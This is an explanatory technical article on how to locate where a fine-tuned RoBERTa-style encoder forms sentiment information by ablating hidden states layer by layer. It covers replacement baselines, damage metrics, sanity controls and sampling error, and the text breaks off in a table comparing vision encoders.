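# Finding where a transformer text classifier forms sentiment information by ablating its hidden states layer by layer

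## How an encoder such as RoBERTa turns a text into a sentiment label

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. A common tool for it is the encoder, a neural network that reads a whole text at once and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each word, based on that word and the words around it. Encoders and the much larger decoders behind chatbots are both transformers, but only decoders generate text. Google's BERT popularised the encoder design in 2018. Researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington released RoBERTa a year later, keeping BERT's architecture but changing how the model is trained. Encoders need little compute to run, and Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) observed in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* that they often match specialised large language models at classification.

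An encoder passes a text through a stack of layers and then outputs a label. The vectors computed in between don't come with descriptions of what they represent, so researchers use ablation to find where the sentiment information arises. They overwrite some of the vectors with something uninformative, at one layer after another, and measure how much worse the predictions become. How to interpret the result depends on how the layers pass information to each other.

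### From text to hidden states

RoBERTa's tokeniser splits a review such as "The plot is thin but I loved it." into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries built from bytes, so it can represent any text. This review becomes nine tokens. The tokeniser adds a special classification token before them, written &lt;s&gt; in RoBERTa and [CLS] in BERT, and an end marker after them. That makes eleven positions, numbered 0 to 10, with the classification token at 0 and "loved" at 7.

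For each token in the text, the model adds a learned vector for the token to a learned vector for its position, then rescales the sum to get the token's embedding. (BERT also adds a vector that marks which sentence of a pair the token belongs to. In a single review, this vector is the same for every token.) RoBERTa-base, the smaller of the two standard sizes, has 125 million parameters. Its embeddings have 768 components, and each token's vector keeps that width through all 12 layers.

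A hidden state is the vector that a layer outputs for one token. h(i, l) denotes the state of the token at position i after layer l, with the embeddings counted as layer 0. For example, h(7, 0) is the embedding of "loved", h(7, 4) is the state at "loved" after four layers, and h(0, 12) is the final state of the classification token. The states at all positions other than 0 are called the word states. Many of these experiments use the Hugging Face library, whose RoBERTa code returns thirteen sets of states in the same order, starting with the embeddings and followed by one set per layer. Some papers number the layers differently. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) numbers BERT's twelve layers from 0 to 11, so its layer 11 is l = 12 here.

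### What one layer does

Each layer has two main parts, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward block then processes each position separately.

Attention runs in 12 parallel heads. A head multiplies every incoming state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each with 64 components. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at every position j, converts the results into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

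a(i, j) = softmax over j of [ q(i) · k(j) / √64 ]

output(i) = Σ a(i, j) v(j), summed over all positions j

If the query at "loved" matches the key at "but", the weight between them is large, and the value at "but" contributes strongly to the output at position 7. In an encoder, every token can draw on the tokens before and after it. The layer joins the 12 outputs and multiplies them by one more matrix to produce a vector of 768 components. We call this vector Attn(i, l).

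The feed-forward block (FFN) expands a state from 768 to 3,072 components, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks it back to 768. It processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them.

Neither part replaces the state it receives. A residual connection adds the part's output to its input, so what was there before is still there unless the layer has written something that cancels it. Layer normalisation (LN) keeps the sums under control. For a vector v whose components have mean μ and standard deviation σ,

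LN(v) = γ (v − μ) / σ + β

where γ and β are learned. Before γ and β act, every normalised state has the same length, √768 or about 27.7, whatever went in.

BERT and RoBERTa normalise after each addition, an arrangement known as post-normalisation. The whole update of one layer is then

u(i, l) = LN( h(i, l−1) + Attn(i, l) )

h(i, l) = LN( u(i, l) + FFN( u(i, l) ) )

Newer encoders mostly use pre-normalisation, which moves the LN to the input of each part and leaves the sum alone:

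u(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + Attn(i, l), with attention computed from LN( h(·, l−1) )

h(i, l) = u(i, l) + FFN( LN( u(i, l) ) )

Pre-normalisation models apply one extra normalisation after the last layer. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* why designers switched to this arrangement. At the start of training, post-normalisation produces large gradients near the output, which make training unstable unless the learning rate begins very low. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-normalisation as the current standard.

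The difference matters to anyone who overwrites hidden states. In a pre-normalised model, the state just before the final LN is the sum of the embedding and every layer's contribution, and it can grow with each layer. In a post-normalised model, it isn't a plain sum, because each LN rescales everything accumulated so far. *Peri-LN* (2025), which compares the two designs, describes the size of hidden states as mostly constant with depth under post-normalisation and as potentially growing exponentially under pre-normalisation. A replacement vector of ordinary size at layer 3 may therefore be far too small at layer 20 of a pre-normalised encoder, whatever it contains.

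ModernBERT, an encoder by Warner and colleagues, is pre-normalised. Its base version has 22 layers, again 768 wide, and accepts up to 8,192 tokens, compared with RoBERTa's 512. Tokens can attend to the whole text only in every third layer, and in the other layers they attend only within a 128-token window. In a long review, the classification token therefore has direct access to most of the words in only a third of the layers, so a depth profile from RoBERTa can't simply be rescaled to ModernBERT's 22 layers.

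### The classification token and the head

After layer 12 a small network, the classification head, produces the label. In the Hugging Face code the head uses only the state at position 0, h(0, 12). It multiplies this state by a 768 × 768 matrix, applies the tanh function, and projects the result onto two scores (logits), one for "negative" and one for "positive". The label with the higher score is the prediction. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which with two labels depend only on the difference between the scores. The margin is this difference, calculated as the score of the correct label minus the score of the other. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a simpler head, a single matrix applied to the same final state.

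The classifier computes the label from the classification token's final vector alone. Every text begins with this same token in the same position, so its initial vector, h(0, 0), is always the same and contains no information about the text. The feed-forward block, the residual connection and layer normalisation all work within a single position, so the classification token can get information about the text only through attention.

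The architecture alone imposes a few limits. At layer 1, the classification token's query is the same for every text because it is computed from h(0, 0). The keys and values vary, but they are computed from embeddings, which encode a word's identity and position and nothing about its neighbours. The token can therefore collect only something like a weighted tally of single words, including both "thin" and "loved", though the layer's feed-forward block can already combine the entries. Word states that reflect context, such as a state at "thin" that registers the "but" after it, exist only from h(i, 1) onwards, so the classification token can draw on them from layer 2. Layer 12 takes the word states h(i, 11) as input, and no later step uses the word states h(i, 12), so overwriting them could not change the label.

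Word positions can also attend to position 0 and take up information the classification token has gathered, so a model may hold the same information in many places. *PoWER-BERT* (Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a fine-tuned BERT by predicting the label from the final state at other positions instead of the classification token, which is the only position the classifier normally uses. Accuracy on a standard set of movie-review sentences fell by an average of 1.2%, from a baseline of 92.43%, so by the last layer the answer was available at many other positions too. The paper also found that the states at different positions grow more alike from layer to layer, and attributed both results to information spreading through attention.

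### How the token gets its role

RoBERTa is first pretrained and then fine-tuned. In pretraining, it learns to predict hidden tokens in up to 160 gigabytes of unlabelled English text. BERT had an additional pretraining task, next-sentence prediction, in which it used the final state of the classification token to predict whether one passage followed the other in the original document. Even with that task, Devlin and colleagues warned that this final state is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning.

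Liu and colleagues dropped next-sentence prediction from RoBERTa after finding that it did not help. In their controlled comparison, models pretrained with the task and fine-tuned for sentiment reached 92.1% or 92.9% accuracy, depending on the input format, and models pretrained without it reached 92.5% or 92.7%. RoBERTa's pretraining therefore has no sentence-level objective. The model predicts each masked token from the state at that token's own position, and it is not trained to build a summary of the text in the classification token at position 0. Other tokens can attend to the classification token during pretraining, so its intermediate states may well contribute, but only to predicting masked tokens.

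In the second round of training, fine-tuning, the experimenter attaches a new classification head with random weights and trains the head and encoder together on labelled examples, minimising −log p(correct label). For RoBERTa, Liu and colleagues used batches of 16 or 32 examples, learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00003 and at most ten passes through the data. Because the head reads only h(0, 12), training pushes all twelve layers to put sentiment information in that hidden state.

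Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, measured how fine-tuning changes RoBERTa-base. They fine-tuned it on each of twelve tasks, including two sentiment tasks, and compared the classification token's states before and after. In the earlier layers, the states stayed similar to those of the original model, but in the later layers they were largely unlike the states at any layer of the original. Phang and colleagues also trained classification heads on the same token in the unchanged pretrained encoder. At every layer, these heads did very poorly compared with heads on the fine-tuned encoder. The experiment tested only the classification token, and the pretrained word states may contain a good deal about sentiment. Still, the results tie the question of where sentiment is formed to a particular fine-tuned model and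 the data used to tune it.

### Three datasets

Three collections of English reviews recur in this research. Each has two labels, positive and negative.

| Dataset | One example | Length in tokens | Over 512 tokens | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | a sentence from a movie review | rarely more than a few dozen | none | 67,000 | 1,800 |
| IMDB | a full film review | 292 on average, 3,045 at most | 12.69% | 25,000 | 25,000 |
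| Yelp Polarity | a full review of a business | 177 on average, 2,066 at most | 4.60% | 560,000 | 38,000 |

SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included in *GLUE*, a suite of language-understanding tests. Its official test labels are not public, so studies such as *EmbBERT* (2025) report results on the validation set, which has only about 800 sentences (*A Flexible Multi-Task Model for BERT Serving*, 2021). With so few examples, an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 percentage points, so a half-point drop at some layer may be noise.

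The figures for IMDB and Yelp Polarity come from Sun and colleagues, who counted tokens with BERT's vocabulary, so RoBERTa's counts will differ somewhat. One IMDB review in eight is too long for either model, so the experimenter has to shorten it. Sun and colleagues got their lowest error on IMDB, 5.42%, by keeping the first 128 and last 382 tokens, compared with 5.63% when they kept only the beginning. The difference is small, but two studies that use IMDB may have given their models different parts of the same reviews.

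The Yelp labels come from star ratings. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) describe counting one and two stars as negative and three and four as positive, but they do not mention five-star reviews. They drew equal numbers of reviews for each label, so random guessing scores 50%. The fine-tuned RoBERTa-base of Phang and colleagues scores 96.1%, which leaves plenty of room for an ablation to lower the score noticeably. Text length affects where that drop appears.

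For the eleven-token review about the thin plot, RoBERTa-base computes 13 × 11 = 143 hidden states. The classification head uses only one of them, the layer-12 state of the classification token at position 0. At layer 0, this token's state contains no information about the review, and each word's state contains no information about how that word relates to the others. By layer 12, the classification token's state contains enough information to determine the label. At which layer and in which tokens does that information form?

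## How a layer-by-layer ablation is run and measured

Researchers look for the answer with a layer sweep, which repeats one overwrite at every layer in turn. Let S be the set of positions to overwrite: position 0 alone for the classification token, or all the other positions for the word states. Let r be the vector that replaces them. The procedure for a 12-layer encoder is then:

1. Freeze the weights of the fine-tuned model and switch off dropout (the random zeroing of components during training), so that the same text always produces the same scores.
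2. Run every evaluation text through the unmodified model. Store the two scores, the predicted label and all thirteen sets of hidden states.
3. Pick a layer l and replace h(i, l) with r at every position i in S. Leave the other states after layer l as they are.
4. Run layers l+1 to 12 and the classification head on this altered set of states.
5. Compare the new scores with the stored ones, text by text, and average over the texts.
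6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every l from 0 to 12, and plot the damage against l.

Storing the states saves computation, because an overwrite after layer l requires running only the 12 − l layers above it. The whole sweep takes 12 + 11 + … + 0 = 78 layer computations per text, as many as six and a half ordinary runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe almost the same procedure for decoder language models, but they replace the states with ones copied from a second text.

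The overwrite happens once. If S contains only the classification token and l = 7, that token enters layer 8 with the vector r, but the word states after layer 7 are intact, and layers 8 to 12 can draw on them again. Because of this recovery, called re-gathering, the sweep measures only the loss that later layers do not repair. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write such an intervention as do(h := h̃), a notation from causal inference. In their view, such a result supports the claim that changing the state changes the output under the tested conditions, but does not establish that the state is *the* mechanism behind the behaviour.

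### Overwriting a state and skipping a layer

State ablation erases everything a token has accumulated up to layer l. Layer skipping erases only what layer l adds, by passing the previous state on unchanged:

state ablation: h̃(i, l) = r

layer skipping: h̃(i, l) = h(i, l−1)

Suppose the classification token has collected all the sentiment information it needs by layer 8. Skipping layer 9 then does little harm, since the state from layer 8 passes directly to layer 10. Overwriting the state after layer 9, however, erases what the first nine layers built up and leaves only layers 10 to 12 to rebuild it. The two curves can therefore look quite different for the same model.

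Some experiments fall between the two. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) replaced the output of one attention block at a time in image classifiers with its average over 256 images. They could replace the output at every token at once because they left the residual connection in place, and it still carried the earlier state forward. In DeiT-Small, a 12-layer vision encoder with 79.85% accuracy before ablation, replacing one block's output lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on average.

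Replacing all the hidden states after layer l removes all information about the text, because layer l+1 receives no other input from it. If the same vector r replaces every state, layers l+1 to 12 perform the same computation for every review and the head returns the same two scores. Every review then gets the same label, which is right for half of a balanced test set. Accuracy is therefore 50% at every layer from 0 to 12, whether sentiment forms early or late, so the result doesn't show where it forms. If r differs by position, the number of tokens can still influence the output, but the words can't. Copying in all the states of another review produces that review's label, which on balanced data is also right about half the time.

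A sweep can locate information only if it leaves some states intact. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) overwrote the image positions in a vision-language model from which a probe could predict a property of a diagram, and compared the damage with that from overwriting an equal number of random positions. For one property, the number of edges, all positions were above the probe's threshold in nearly every tested layer. Both conditions therefore replaced the same states in those layers and the difference was zero, so the experiment could not show whether the model used the information.

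### What to write in place of a state

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no null value, so every ablation has to replace the hidden state with some other vector. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways this replacement can hurt performance. Deletion is the loss of information that the original state carried. Spoofing is the harm caused by the new vector itself, either because it resembles the state of a different text or because it conflicts with the intact states in a way that never occurred in training. A sweep for sentiment is meant to measure deletion, and the common replacements differ mainly in how much spoofing they add.

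The simplest choice is the zero vector:

r = 0

Zeroing a hidden state needs no data and is identical for every model and dataset. But nothing in training makes zero mean "no information", and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value to the model. A state can be split into its average over texts and the part specific to this text, h = μ + δ, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for attention heads. Zeroing removes both parts, and μ may hold information unrelated to sentiment. In RoBERTa-base, for example, components 77 and 588 contribute most to predicting a token's position, according to *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020). Zeroing a word's state removes this position information along with the word's meaning.

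Replacing the state with its mean removes only δ:

r = μ(i, l) = (1/N) Σ hₙ(i, l), summed over N reference texts

For word states, the experimenter can also average over positions, as Yoshida and colleagues did, which removes positional information too. The choice between zero and the mean matters more when μ is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tried both on individual units of decoder models. In five model families whose mean activations were close to zero, the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose means often differ clearly from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

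The mean also has weaknesses. It depends on the reference texts. An average over mostly positive reviews leans positive, and an average over short SST-2 sentences may not suit long IMDB reviews. The model may also never produce a vector like the mean. In a post-normalised encoder, all states have the same length before the final scaling and shift, so averaging states that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. If positive reviews clustered around one direction and negative reviews around another at right angles to it, the midpoint would have 71% of the normal length.

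A state shuffled in from another text avoids this problem:

r = h′(i, l), where h′ comes from a randomly drawn text

A hidden state taken from another text is one the model really computes, but it carries that text's sentiment. The result therefore mixes the effect of removing the original information with the effect of inserting misleading information, and on balanced data half the donor texts share the original label. This replacement also changes the state more than the mean does. The squared distance between two independently drawn states is on average twice the squared distance from a state to the mean, so the typical distance is about √2 times as great. Kousar and Zia saw the consequence in the vision model MambaVision-T, where replacing a block's output with its output for another image did significantly more damage than replacing it with the mean in seven of twelve blocks, and less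 in none.

Random noise comes in two forms:

r = h(i, l) + ε

r = μ + σz, with z drawn from a standard normal distribution for each component

Adding noise leaves the original state in the sum, so Li and Janson count it as only partial ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the outcome depends heavily on the noise level, and that a model can recover the right answer if the noise is slightly too weak. The second form erases the state and matches the mean and spread of each component, but it ignores how components vary together, so the result can still be unlike any real state.

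A learned baseline vector is a constant that the experimenter trains, usually one per layer. Li and Janson choose the constant that minimises the expected loss between the ablated model's output and the original output:

r = a*, where a* = argmin over a of E[ loss( output with a, original output ) ]

Among replacements that don't depend on the text, a* does the least damage on average, so any extra damage from another one is spoofing. In GPT-2 small, a decoder completing sentences with the correct name, a* at the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as a shuffled-in activation. By this standard, most of the damage the simpler methods measured there did not come from lost information. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) used a learned vector b(l) for BERT, because zero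 "makes a strong assumption about the geometry of the feature space". Its method, DiffMask, trains a mask z(i) together with b(l) and replaces each state with z(i) h(i, l) + (1 − z(i)) b(l), to mask as many states as possible without changing the output much. The drawback is that each layer needs its own trained vector, which suits the texts it was fitted to, and a poor fit at one layer looks the same as that layer mattering more.

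Activation patching takes the state from a deliberately chosen partner text:

r = h*(i, l), where h* comes from a text that differs in sentiment and little else

For "The plot is thin but I loved it." the partner could be "The plot is thin but I hated it." Syntax, topic and position stay the same, so only the change from "loved" to "hated" can affect the output. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used templates to build such pairs for decoder models. Natural reviews rarely have a partner this close. For the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, Tigges and colleagues dropped the 17% of phrases that their model misclassified, then paired phrases with the same number of tokens. The resulting 460 pairs could differ in much more than sentiment.

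Patching the last token's state also inevitably succeeds near the final layer, because the output depends on that state alone, so the informative part of the curve is where it rises. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, replaced this state with the one from another text in ten decoder models, five consecutive layers at a time. In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, patching early layers had no effect, but patching from about layer 10 onward transferred the other text's emotion with a high success rate.

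The choice of replacement value matters more when more of the network is replaced. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the results of removing a few important components differed by at most seven points between zero, mean and shuffled-in replacements. Keeping only those components and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with shuffled-in values. Overwriting every word state in a sweep is closer to this second experiment than overwriting a single token is.

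### What the next layer does with a zeroed state

Suppose the experimenter zeroes the classification token after layer l in RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa add a learned constant, the bias, to every query, key and value. A zero state multiplied by any matrix is zero, so only the biases remain:

q(0) = b_Q, k(0) = b_K, v(0) = b_V

The token still attends to the words, but with a query that is now the same for every review. It collects a vector Attn(0, l+1) from them, and the layer adds this to the residual, which is zero:

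u(0, l+1) = LN( 0 + Attn(0, l+1) )

Layer normalisation brings the attention output to full length, however small it is. For example, it would stretch an output of length 7 roughly fourfold, to the ordinary state's length of about 28. In an ordinary run, the old state would have made up most of the sum.

After the layer's attention step, the classification token's state is back to normal length but consists entirely of what that step collected, which includes some of the lost information. The feed-forward block never received such a mixture during training. In the same layer, word positions that attend to position 0 receive the constant b_V instead of the usual value, so their states shift too. These side effects will cause some of the damage to the output.

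(Pre-normalised encoders behave differently. Their layer normalisation turns a zero state into the learned shift β before attention, and the sum restarts from zero with no rescaling, so later layers' contributions carry more weight than usual.)

The side effects of ablation are easy to isolate at layer 0, where the classification token's embedding is the same for every review. Replacing it with its mean or with the embedding from another review therefore changes nothing. Zeroing it does change the computation, but any accuracy lost must come from the unnatural vector, since the embedding contained no sentiment information to delete.

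### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is the model's accuracy before ablation minus its accuracy after ablation at layer l. It is easy to compare with chance, but it detects an effect only when ablation changes a predicted label.

The margin change can detect effects that accuracy misses. It is the average of m − m(l) over all texts, where m is the margin before ablation and m(l) is the margin after ablating layer l. Suppose five reviews have margins of 6.0, 5.2, 4.1, 3.0 and −1.0, the last one misclassified, and an ablation halves every margin. The average margin falls from 3.46 to 1.73, but accuracy stays at 80% because the same four reviews are still classified correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer score differences such as the margin for this reason, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports the fractional decrease in the difference,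 which would be 50% here.

Probabilities partly hide the same loss, because a drop in margin from 6 to 3 lowers the probability of the correct label only from 99.8% to 95.3%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that switching between probability and score difference in GPT-2 XL changed which token positions appeared important.

The average margin can also stay the same when ablation causes new errors. Suppose the replacement vector pushes every review towards "positive" by two points. Positive reviews gain two points of margin and negative reviews lose two, so the average doesn't change on balanced data. But every negative review that had a margin below two is now misclassified. Reporting the average margin for each class separately reveals this shift. A smaller margin can also mean lower confidence with no loss of evidence. Kousar and Zia distinguished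 between these by tracking the rank of the correct class among 1,000, which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. With only two labels, however, the rank gives no more information than accuracy.

The share of labels flipped is the percentage of texts whose predicted label changes, whether the new label is right or wrong. If an ablation turns 30 correct predictions wrong and 10 wrong ones correct among 872 sentences, 4.6% of labels flip but accuracy falls by only 2.3 points. In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) used this measure on a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to label emotions. They altered selected groups of feed-forward neurons in layer 10, setting active neurons to zero and the others to their mean. This changed the model's decision for 32.4% of 6,400 sentences, but we cannot tell from that figure how many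 of the new decisions were worse.

Divergence compares the whole output distributions and needs no correct labels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original probabilities p and the new ones p̃ is

KL(p ‖ p̃) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p̃(y) ), summed over the labels y

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the review whose margin falls from 6 to 3, it is about 0.04 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Divergence detects changes too small to flip a label, but it also rises when an ablation makes the model more confident in the right answer, so it measures how much an ablation changes the output, not whether the change is harmful.

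### Controls

Several interventions have a result that follows from the architecture, and running them first catches errors in the code.

| Intervention | Result in a correct setup |
|---|---|
| Write every state back unchanged | Same scores as before |
| Overwrite the classification token after layer 12 with a constant | One label for every text, about 50% accuracy |
| Overwrite the word states after layer 12 | No change |
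| Replace the classification token at layer 0 with its mean | No change |
| Patch the classification token after layer 12 from a text with the opposite label | The partner's scores exactly, so the label flips if the model classifies both texts correctly |

Kousar and Zia's version of the first check gave a divergence of 0.0000008 and changed no predictions. If overwriting the last classification-token state leaves accuracy above chance, the code is probably altering the wrong token, the wrong layer or a copy that the head never uses.

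A random-position control measures how much accuracy falls when the same number of positions is overwritten at random. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 to 94.9% accuracy and zeroed a group of tokens selected by the geometry of the hidden states. Zeroing these tokens after layer 1 reduced accuracy to 61.1%. Zeroing the same number of random tokens reduced it to 77.9%, so half of the 34-point drop did not depend on which tokens were chosen. The random control reduced accuracy less deeper in the model, to 89.6% at layer 3 and 90.4% at layer 12.

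The last figure, a loss of 4.5 points, is odd because word states after layer 12 can't affect the label. It suggests that the random draws sometimes included the classification token, at position 0, or that "layer 12" meant the input to the last layer. A random-position control for word states should exclude position 0.

Matching positions does not control for the size of the change. Kousar and Zia write an ablation as an added vector, Δ = r − h, and compare it with a copy of Δ whose components are shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but no longer lines up with what the block computed. The difference in damage is their estimate of how much the content mattered. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the real ablation did 1.4 points of damage and the shuffled one did 10.1. Since a meaningless change of the same size can do more damage than the real ablation,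 large damage alone is weak evidence about what a layer held. In other DeiT-Small layers, the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled one.

One shuffle is not enough, since the estimate for one block of another vision model, Swin-T, fell from 1.65 points with a single shuffle to 0.32 with ten. Shuffling can also be too disruptive where a few components are much larger than the rest, because it moves their values into components that are normally small. RoBERTa has such outliers, so randomly flipping the signs of Δ's components, an alternative from Kousar and Zia, would be a sensible second control there.

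A control task tests whether a layer matters for sentiment specifically or for tasks in general. In Llama 3.2 1B, Tak and colleagues found that the middle layers that carried emotion information were not critical for a syntactic task with a similar format. The final layers mattered most for that task.

### Sampling error

An accuracy p measured on n texts has a standard error of √( p(1 − p) / n ). At 94% accuracy this gives:

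SST-2, 872 validation sentences: √(0.94 × 0.06 / 872) = 0.0080, or 0.8 percentage points

IMDB, 25,000 test reviews: √(0.94 × 0.06 / 25,000) = 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the measured accuracy, from roughly 92.4% to 95.6% on SST-2 and from 93.7% to 94.3% on IMDB.

A sweep compares two runs on the same texts, which makes the comparison more precise because texts whose predicted label stays the same cancel out. If b predictions go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the accuracy drop is (b − c)/n, where n is the number of texts. McNemar's statistic, (b − c)² / (b + c), tests whether b and c differ by more than chance would allow. With b = 30 and c = 10 on SST-2, the drop is 2.3 points with a standard error of 0.7, and p = 0.002. With b = 12 and c = 8, the drop is about half a point and p = 0.37. The same half-point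 drop on IMDB, such as from b = 325 and c = 200, would be far beyond chance.

Testing many layers makes a false positive more likely. If twelve layers had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be 46%. Kousar and Zia use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of twelve p-values with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on. The 2.3-point drop would still be significant after this correction. For margins and divergences, which are averages rather than counts, they resample the test items 2,000 times and recompute the difference each time.

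A layer can have an effect even if ablating it causes no significant drop in accuracy. If an ablation flips 20 predicted labels on SST-2, the standard error of the accuracy difference is about half a point, so a true loss of up to nearly one point could go unnoticed. None of these calculations covers differences between training runs. Kousar and Zia could not measure those differences because they had only one released set of weights for each MambaVision size, but anyone who fine-tunes RoBERTa can repeat the sweep on models trained from several random seeds.

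## What ablating the classification token at each layer shows

Overwriting the classification token with a constant after layer 12 always destroys the prediction, but overwriting it a few layers earlier may have almost no effect, because the remaining layers can gather the sentiment information again from the words' hidden states.

### How later layers recover erased information

Suppose RoBERTa is processing "The plot is thin but I loved it" and the experimenter replaces the classification token's state after layer 7 with its mean over many reviews. The token enters layer 8 with no information about this review, so its query is the same for every text, as it was in layer 1. But the keys and values at "thin", "but" and "loved" come from intact word states that have passed through seven layers. If the token's query matches the key at "loved", attention adds information from the value at "loved"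 to the token's state.

After layer 8, the token's state contains some sentiment information again. Its query in layer 9 therefore depends on the review, so the attention heads can select words more precisely. In layers 10, 11 and 12, the token attends to the review again. If the token is overwritten after layer 11, it can attend to the review only in layer 12, using a query that doesn't depend on the review.

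The classification token can regain the lost information from two sources. The first is the hidden states of the words that expressed it, since word states can still be matched to their input tokens after many layers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed this in a pre-trained BERT by training a mapping from hidden states back to input embeddings, using 408 sentence pairs, and checking whether the nearest embedding in the same text belonged to the right token. For most states it did, though less reliably in the later layers. The second source is information copied from the classification token itself, because word positions may have taken up part of what it collected during the first seven layers.

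The damage from ablating the classification token at layer l reflects only the information that later layers did not recover, so it doesn't show where that information first formed. If the hidden states of the words already encoded by layer 4 that "loved" outweighs "thin", but the classification token received that result at layer 10, the damage curve would rise at layer 10.

Replacing the classification token's hidden state with its mean always causes no damage at layer 0 and total damage at layer 12, so only the damage at the layers in between depends on what the model learned.

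### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, layers 1 to 6 each add 0.1 to the classification token's margin, layers 7 to 9 add 0.6 each, layers 10 and 11 add 1.0 each, and layer 12 adds 0.2. The total is 0.6 + 1.8 + 2.0 + 0.2 = 4.6. Erasing the token after layer l removes the contributions of layers 1 to l and leaves the rest.

| Overwritten after layer | Margin the token already held | Margin that survives erasure | Accuracy after erasure | Margin after patching from an opposite review |
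|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 98.9% | 4.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 97.7% | 3.4 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 86.4% | −0.2 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 72.6% | −2.2 |
| 11 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 54.0% | −4.2 |
| 12 | 4.6 | 0 | 50.0% | −4.6 |

The accuracies assume that individual margins are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 2, although the layer 12 accuracy is 50% for any standard deviation. Erasure after layer 6 removes 13% of the margin but lowers accuracy by only 1.2 points. Accuracy then falls by 32 points between layers 9 and 11. The small, steady contribution of the first six layers would therefore be visible in a plot of the margin but hardly noticeable in a plot of accuracy.

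The last column shows the effect of patching, which replaces the state with one from a mirror-image review of the opposite sentiment. Patching removes the token's evidence and inserts equally strong evidence for the other label, so it lowers the margin twice as much as erasure does. The average margin turns negative at layer 9 under patching but stays positive until layer 12 under erasure, so two researchers using different methods could report different critical layers for the same model.

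The example assumes additivity, meaning that each layer adds the same amount whatever state the token is in. Under this assumption, the rise in damage from layer l−1 to layer l equals layer l's own contribution, and the margin that survives is what the later layers would have added without the ablation, not information they gathered again after it was removed.

In a real model, what a layer adds depends on its input. In RoBERTa, for example, layer normalisation gives newly collected information a larger share of the token when the old state is gone. Suppose that after an erasure at layer 9, layers 10 and 11 add 1.6 each instead of 1.0. The surviving margin is then 3.4, and the damage is 1.2, half of what the token held. The damage can also exceed what the token held. If the heads in layers 10 and 11 need a review-specific query to find the right words, they may add only 0.5 each, which raises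 the damage to 3.4.

An experimenter can measure this reaction by storing what each later layer adds in an ordinary run, erasing the token after layer l, and adding the stored contributions in place of new ones. In the case with extra recovery, the margin is 2.2 with the stored contributions and 3.4 when the later layers recompute them, so re-gathering accounts for 1.2. This method works directly in a pre-normalised encoder, where the layers' contributions simply add up until the final normalisation. In RoBERTa, the experimenter also has to decide how to treat the rescaling at every step.

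### The shuffling experiment on vision encoders

No published study appears to have run exactly this sweep on a RoBERTa or BERT sentiment classifier. The cleanest tests are on vision encoders, which treat patches of an image as tokens and usually add a classification token.

A lab note from January 2026, *Early information in ViT CLS tokens is not used*, covers five of them, all standard 12-layer models. The author drew random batches of 128 images from ImageNet-1k. In each run, the author shuffled the classification tokens among the images in a batch at one layer, left the image tokens in place and ran the later layers. A shuffled token returns to its own image once in 128 times on average, and two random images rarely share one of the dataset's 1,000 classes, so shuffling removes nearly all correct class information from the token. Separately, the author trained a linear probe at each layer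 to predict the class from the unshuffled token.

Probe accuracy rose gradually through the layers in all five models, but shuffling tokens hardly changed the accuracy of the models' own predictions until the last few layers. The small effect in the earlier layers is more striking because shuffling also gives each image misleading evidence from another image, which should make the damage worse.

The models use different tokens for the final prediction, so the author also switched off the alternatives to the classification token where possible.

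| Model | Source of the prediction | Shuffling at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | classification token | accuracy falls to chance |
| BEiT | classification token | accuracy falls to chance |
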